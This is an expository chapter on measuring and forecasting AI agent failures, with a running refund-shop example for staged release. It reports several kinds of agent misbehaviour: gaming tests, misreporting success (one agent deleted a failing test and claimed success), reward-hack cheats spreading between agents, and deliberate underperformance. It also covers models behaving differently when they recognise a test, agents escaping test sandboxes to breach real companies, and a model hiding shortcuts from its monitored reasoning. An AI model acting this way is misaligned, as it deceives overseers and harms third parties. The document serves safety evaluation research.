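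Conservative Bayesian methods require less input from experts. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from an expert's claim about a failure probability, in which the expert is only partly confident. They then assume the worst about everything the expert has not specified.

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the refund agent fails in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. In the worst case, the agent fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 if the expert is right and in every conversation if the expert is wrong. Before any tests, the probability that the agent fails in the next conversation could therefore be about 10%.

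A thousand clean conversations rule out an agent that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate q that is low enough to survive the tests fairly often but high enough to do harm. With y = 0.0001, the probability that the next conversation fails is

[0.9y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ].

For n = 1,000, this reaches a maximum of about 1.4 in 10,000, when q is about 1.1 in 1,000. The same tests would give about 10 in 10,000 if every failure rate had seemed equally likely at the start, so even a fairly modest prior helps a great deal.

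But the expert's initial confidence has to be justified. If the expert is only 50% sure, the result rises to about 3.8 in 10,000. More testing brings both figures closer to 1 in 10,000 but never below it, because the expert's statement allows for a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. For a pump, the initial confidence might come from decades of experience with similar pumps. Experts have much less evidence about a new language model, whose failures may not resemble those of the previous one.

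### Searching for failures

Most random tests are wasted on easy cases. In adversarial search, a person or a program looks for inputs that make the agent fail, changes the most promising ones and tries again. This can find in an hour a failure that random testing would miss in a year. But if 30 out of 100 attacks succeed, that doesn't mean the agent fails 30% of the time in real use, because the attacks are not a sample from the operational profile.

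Importance sampling recovers the rate by giving each test a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent fails in test i and 0 if it doesn't. A case that is 50 times as common in the tests as in real use counts for one-fiftieth. On average the estimate is right, because multiplying by P/Q cancels the effect of choosing cases with probability Q.

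Suppose 1% of real complaints mention a bereavement. The shop runs 1,000 tests, half of which mention one, and the agent makes an undeserved payment in 20 of those 500 and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 2%. Bereavements make up 1% of real complaints but 50% of the tests, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate for real complaints is therefore 20 × 0.02/1,000, or 4 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random complaints would probably have found no such failures.

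The ordinary complaints now have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A single failure among them would have added about 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, so 500 clean tests give little reassurance about the other 99% of customers. The method also requires that the tests can produce every kind of failure that occurs in real use, and that P is known. The shop can count bereavements in its records, but nobody can say how often customers will type a particular string of odd characters that an attack program found.

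A search without weights also gives little information when it finds no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to ever occur in use.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A language model that refuses a dangerous request may have been close to answering it. A simple count of failures misses this, but Jones and colleagues capture it by measuring, for each request, the probability that the model produces the harmful output. They either sample many answers or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly.

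Small probabilities add up. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. The most dangerous requests matter most, and a larger number of requests will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the increase often follows a pattern. They convert each probability p into a score,

−ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of requests.

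For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability p of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a probability of about 0.6% for the worst request in 10,000, and applying it once more gives about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model seem safer than it is.

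A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger still, at 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were higher. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, the average error was 0.05 on the ordinary probability scale.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the test requests came from the same source as the requests being forecast. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change, although they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The method therefore helps with the difference in scale between testing and use, but it still needs a test sample from the right operational profile.

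### Why one success is weak evidence

A single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and five successes in a row with one as high as 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few trials.) This uncertainty matters more because language models don't always succeed at tasks they can do.

Rabanser and colleagues ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The results still varied from run to run. Their measure of consistency for one task is

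(2s − 1)²,

where s is the share of successful runs. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Average consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

Some of the variation came from the wording of the request. Many agents handled tool failures well but did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, while a combined reliability score improved only slightly.

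The newest of those models date from mid-2026, and later ones have improved. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model answers c of n attempts correctly, the probability that k attempts drawn from them are all correct is

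C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has an 83% chance of being right on one attempt. The chance that four attempts include at least one correct answer is 100%, but the chance that all four are correct is only 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, up from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Models that differ little on a single try can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

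These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, and the questions are single exchanges rather than long tasks. People also made mistakes, with 90.8% accuracy on the questions they were tested on.

If a model failed 3% of the time independently on every attempt, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

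The shop needs different tests for these two kinds of failure. Repeating a conversation reveals the occasional ones, but if the agent always handles a certain complaint correctly, repeating it adds nothing. To bound the overall failure rate, the shop should use its 30,000 runs to test 30,000 different complaints. If it tested 3,000 complaints ten times each, it could be sure only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

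A majority vote among several attempts can correct an occasional mistake, but not one that the model makes every time. Asking other models may not help either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but rarely on the other three.

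## Do tests predict how agents behave once deployed?

The failure rate a developer measures in tests is a forecast of the rate in real use, and the developer can check it after release. OpenAI has published such a check for several of its models, using tests built from real conversations.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with conversations between users and an earlier model. Their software picks a user's message at random and deletes everything after it. OpenAI's new, unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checks the reply against a fixed list of misbehaviors, and the forecast is the share of replies that show at least one. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

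The shop could do this with last month's complaints, so that its tests match the operational profile more closely.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the second set. The researchers later corrected two errors, and both corrections made the method look worse. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective.

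### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI also tests new models on hard prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The study could compare the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the tests could not detect changes in real use. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead is narrower, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 compared with 16 for the hard prompts.

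The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will score well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2's old rates predict the real rates almost as well as the simulation does, with a correlation of 0.87 compared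 with 0.88.

A tougher test is whether the simulation predicts rates better than assuming they won't change. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but there was no statistical evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

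The forecast also tended to be too optimistic. It was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 kinds of harmful content.

### The 21-fold error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

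Such an error can arise in two main ways. Users may have different conversations with the new model, or the simulation may not reproduce the real model's working conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Any gap between its simulated and real rates must then come from the simulated conditions. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with those on GPT-5.2's, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

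Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from the simulated conditions. Without the problem in those conditions, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. Developers can also check for such faults before a release by simulating the current model, whose real rates they already know, but they would miss a fault that affects only the new model.

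The method can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. After GPT-5.4's release, a similar search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The search can therefore rule out new misbehaviour at or above that rate if it detects everything that appears at least 10 times, but so far calculator hacking is the only evidence that it does.

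A sample of this size will probably still miss much rarer failures, and old conversations contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

### Agents that use tools

The main study covers chat, not agents. It excluded Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one reply at a time.

An agent is harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and services at that moment. Rebuilding that state is often impractical, but giving an unreleased agent access to live systems instead could cause the harm that the developers want to forecast.

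Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

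A simulation that GPT-5.4 cannot distinguish from real use may still give poor forecasts, especially since GPT-5.4 also generated the simulated responses and may have overlooked its own mistakes. Better evidence is that simulated and real misbehaviour rates were similar when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no later rates to compare them with. OpenAI has continued with the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section of forecasts from internal Codex sessions.

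Chat results are a poor substitute for forecasts of how coding agents will behave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task in only about 0.26% of its replies. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the definitions differ and a session contains many replies. But a company that used the chat rate to plan for coding agents could badly underestimate how often they misrepresent their success.

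A customer-service agent with a few tools is easier to simulate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, using made-up tool responses in the same format as real ones. These simulations caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Nubank doesn't expect them to match real use perfectly, and also evaluates its agents with live customers. A simulated payment system would help the refund shop in the same way, but it would reveal the duplicate payments only if somebody had built that behaviour into it.

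Companies keep their users' conversations private, so outside researchers need other data. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The failure rates they predicted were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat data also let them correctly predict which of two models would misbehave more often, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. OpenAI calls these predictions of failure rates "surprisingly accurate". They can show roughly how common a problem is, but are often too inaccurate to show whether a new model is safer than the last.

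### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is.

The most direct way to measure whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test.

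The researchers summarise the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two test transcripts score 1.0 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.8 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

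The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Models released since then may do better.

These figures depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. Every model in one experiment rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect. A replayed conversation may therefore still carry traces of the model that wrote its earlier replies. This probably matters less when the models belong to one family, as in OpenAI's study, than when an outsider tests one company's model on conversations from another's.

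Smaller models are worse at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, more than most of the gains from making it ten times larger. Those gains averaged about 0.07.

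Much of this apparent awareness was models recognizing the format of the prompts. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts by Viliana Devbunova, in which some realistic requests are written like benchmark questions and some test questions are written casually. The best score on these prompts was only 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. Testers can therefore make tests harder to recognize by avoiding exam-style questions.

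Simulated deployment conversations resemble real ones more closely than standard tests do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They also looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its overseers will judge it. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on these measures.

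### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. This fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, so telling models they are being tested can make them look safer. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. The models may have been responding to any hint that their answer mattered.

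Other effects went in the opposite direction. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's rate of compliance with the requests by 30 percentage points. In another model, the researchers altered the internal signal that separates tests from real use. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they pushed the signal towards "test" and less often when they pushed it towards "real use". These are small open models, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

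*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. In one study of open reasoning models, written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. In another, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, so part of the apparent benefit of training models not to scheme may have come from models recognising the test.

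*When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026) found that telling models about the evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky actions. But it also made them underperform on purpose slightly more often, which could lead developers to underestimate what a model can do.

A model can also do harm by treating real use as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that broke into real systems after their instructions wrongly called the setting a simulation.

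### Why silence is weak evidence

Many developers search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably a test". Such a remark is useful evidence that the model suspects a test, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every test transcript as a test, but remarks about being tested appeared in its reasoning in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the alignment tests. The researchers found no such remarks in tests of ability. The question may have prompted the recognition, and the model had the complete transcript when it answered, which it does not have while working. The share of runs in which GPT-5.2 noticed the test while working is therefore probably between the rate of recognition when asked and the rate of remarks in its reasoning.

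Li and colleagues treat spoken awareness as a lower limit on actual awareness for the same reason. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. Training can also change the rate of spoken awareness, which rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even a model's direct answers may not reveal what it has recognised. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still tell whether they were under oversight almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Developers can use such classifiers on their own models, but outside testers usually can't.

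No single number fully measures evaluation awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared six related measures and found a significant correlation in only 1 of the 15 pairs. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting different kinds of verbalised awareness separately because they affect behaviour differently.

### When one agent copies another

These tests all examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly use groups of agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such groups in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

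Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

Vaid then put the agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

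The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, though the effect is still very large. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A later experiment kept the sentence and changed only the number of cheats in the file. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

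In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Honest code always failed, so agents could still learn how to pass from a rejected cheat. Warnings from an honest teammate helped more, but their timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the file marked the cheat as accepted.

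Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no labels, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when these networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This shows that agents can behave well in a group, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would break out in ordinary work.

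A shared record of past refunds could spread failures among the shop's agents. If one agent avoids the £200 cap by splitting a claim across two orders, and the record marks both payments as approved, other agents may copy the method. Their failures would no longer be independent, so the 3/n bound from tests of a single agent would not apply to the group.

### When nobody is responsible

Groups can also fail without any bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

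Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but an average of $1,000 pays for treating only 14. No program could keep to that average and treat every patient with sepsis, so the agents had to choose between saving money and saving patients.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, in which agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company that had tested only single agents, or only one kind of team task, could not have predicted these results.

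On the sepsis task, teams seem to have done worse than single agents mainly because team members kept to their own part of the job. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This explanation fits the news task less well.

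Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to give one agent the job of enforcing it, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent, but on the news task Claude Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short. The study tested only Claude models, so a company that uses another model or divides the work differently would need to test its own team.

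## What do staged training and staged release add?

Some failures appear only when an agent meets real customers, real software or other agents, so no test before release will catch them all. Staged training and release let developers look for these failures while little is at stake. Developers raise an agent's capability, freedom or number of users in steps and decide after each step whether to go on.

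### From a simulated shop to a real one

The shop could introduce its refund agent in five stages.

| Stage | What is real | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the agent | 30,000 varied complaints without a forbidden refund |
| Isolated environment | The agent and a copy of the payment software that can't reach real money or the internet | 3,000 complaints without a forbidden or duplicate refund |
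| Supervision | Everything, but a manager approves each action | 1,000 proposed actions, none of which the manager had to stop |
| Few users | Everything, for 1% of customers | 10,000 actions without a serious failure |
| General release | Everything, for all customers | None, but monitoring continues and the shop can go back a stage |

Each stage replaces an assumption with real conditions. For example, a copy of the real payment software may pay twice, even if nobody simulated that fault. The third stage introduces real customers, who try tricks that nobody simulated. In the fourth, the agent acts without a manager for the first time.

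During the supervised stage, the shop has to count the bad refunds the agent proposes. A careful manager stops all of them, so none would be paid even if the agent performed badly.

The shop should write down the conditions in advance, including how often the agent may retake a stage. An agent that fails in 0.3% of its actions has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure. But if the team makes a small, ineffective repair after each failed attempt, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

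### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed an early version of staging in 2012 and restated it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He expected future agents to learn environment models too complex for people to understand, so designers would be unable to build in the detailed safeguards that self-driving cars have.

In the first stage, his agent builds a model of its environment and takes no actions, so it can't do harm while the model is still poor. The designers choose how long a history it learns from and how much computing power it gets. They then define a utility function over the learned model, and in the second stage the agent acts to increase its utility.

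For refunds, the system could learn from years of complaint records in the first stage. The designers could then reward a state of the modelled world, such as "this customer has received the right refund once", instead of a message on a screen. Hibbard argues that utility functions of this kind prevent self-delusion, in which an agent raises its score by corrupting its own observations.

Hibbard himself pointed out some of the design's gaps. His earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), warns that the designers' description of an object may match nothing in the agent's learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Even when the description matches, the model is only an approximation, and so is any utility function defined over it.

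An agent that only watches also has to learn from other people's actions. The shop's records show how customers respond to its staff, but not how they would respond to an agent that answers in two seconds and can keep arguing indefinitely. The second stage would therefore still need to proceed in small steps. Hibbard's book also discusses, in a chapter on testing, the problem that an agent under test might act in the real world.

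### What laboratories do now

Large developers use most of these stages. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training measures, runtime safeguards, external testing, a trusted-access programme for selected users, and monitoring after launch. It also assesses the model's use in Google's own AI research, which comes before any release. Google found that the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly and that people remained involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate.

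Developers can use test results to decide the terms of a release as well as whether it goes ahead. In 2025, Anthropic used its test results in deciding to release Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter Level 2 standard.

A release limited to a few users can also reach more people than the developer intended. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access through one of its suppliers.

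Developers can also divide training into stages by saving copies of a model at intervals and testing each one. This tells them roughly when a behaviour began and gives them an earlier version to return to. In one experiment, researchers let a model learn to exploit flaws in realistic coding tasks. Its results on all six of their tests for other bad behaviour worsened at about the point where it exploited flaws in more than 2% of attempts. Testers who had seen only the finished model would have found the problem without learning when it started.

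### How large can the next step be?

Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 supervised actions without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the next stage has 10,000 actions, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 30 failures. The agent may do much better than that, but the first stage doesn't show that it will.

In general, after n clean actions, a stage of m actions could bring up to about

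3 × m/n

failures. Only the growth from one stage to the next matters. A tenfold step could bring 30 failures whether it goes from 1,000 actions to 10,000 or from a million to ten million, and doubling could bring 6. To keep the figure at 1, each stage can be only a third as long as the whole record so far. A shop that starts with 1,000 clean actions would then need about 24 further stages to reach a million, compared with three tenfold steps.

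The shop can limit the damage by stopping at the first failure. At a rate of 0.3%, the first failure comes after about 333 actions on average. If somebody checks the results only every 2,000 actions, about six failures happen before anyone notices. Checking more often can therefore protect customers as much as a smaller stage does.

It is also safer to define a stage by a number of actions, with an automatic stop, than by a number of days, because agents act quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 20,000 actions would produce 60 failures before staff returned on Monday.

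This arithmetic protects the shop only if single failures are recoverable and the agent's behaviour changes gradually enough that each stage is a guide to the next. The shop can recover from 30 wrong refunds of £200, which cost £6,000, but it might not recover if the first failure were a leak of its customers' bank details.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent that completes a million actions without a failure could still fail three times in the next million. If one failure is too many, developers need another way to deal with irreversible actions. A run-time check can block some of them. Developers can make others recoverable by changing the surrounding system, for example by having the shop hold every refund for 24 hours before it pays, or keep deleted files for a month. Such changes often take less work than enough testing to show that a mistake is very rare, but they can't make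 a secret private again once a stranger has read it.

For harm of that kind, developers rely on early stages in which the agent can't reach anything real. In July 2026, two companies disclosed that this isolation had failed.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities, with their safeguards deliberately reduced, when agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule triggered only by a planned release would not have covered it. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings and worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment.

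The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment, or while interacting with it, and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest case to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its hacking tests the same day and told the organisations four days later. Two of the three had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). In August, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further cases, which Constantin (2026) describes in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI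 and UK reveal*.

According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial stage of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including an affected run, and a 95% chance would have required about 70,000 runs. These estimates treat the runs as independent, which they were not. The six affected runs came from three incidents and depended on how particular test environments were set up, so different environments could have produced none or many more.

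Isolation is thus a safety claim that needs its own evidence. For example, engineers could try to escape the environment before they put an agent in it. Lawmakers have sometimes treated tests as harmless. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger, yet the bill's duty to report incidents would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft predates the disclosure, which may explain the exemption.

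### When abilities appear suddenly

The other condition is that behaviour changes gradually. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that developers can keep up with the current pace. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

Fast but gradual progress can look abrupt to someone who tests only complete tasks. Suppose a break-in takes 100 steps, all of which must succeed. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task in about 0.003% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A company that counts only successful break-ins would see none from an agent that gets 90% of steps right and many from one that gets 99% right.

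Testers who measured the individual steps would have anticipated the change. They should therefore record how far an agent gets, even when it fails. This works only if they know which steps a task involves, but an agent may find a shorter route that nobody considered.

How an agent uses its abilities can also change suddenly. For example, true reward can collapse as optimisation of an incomplete score gets stronger. Smaller training steps between tests make such a change easier to catch, but no fixed step size is certain to be small enough.

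### When training hides the warning signs

Google found a different problem, a fault in the measurement itself. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is taking shortcuts, such as tricking a test instead of solving the task. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that one training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

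Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, measured by the words it used. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports a 26% increase in signs of shortcuts in the finished solutions.

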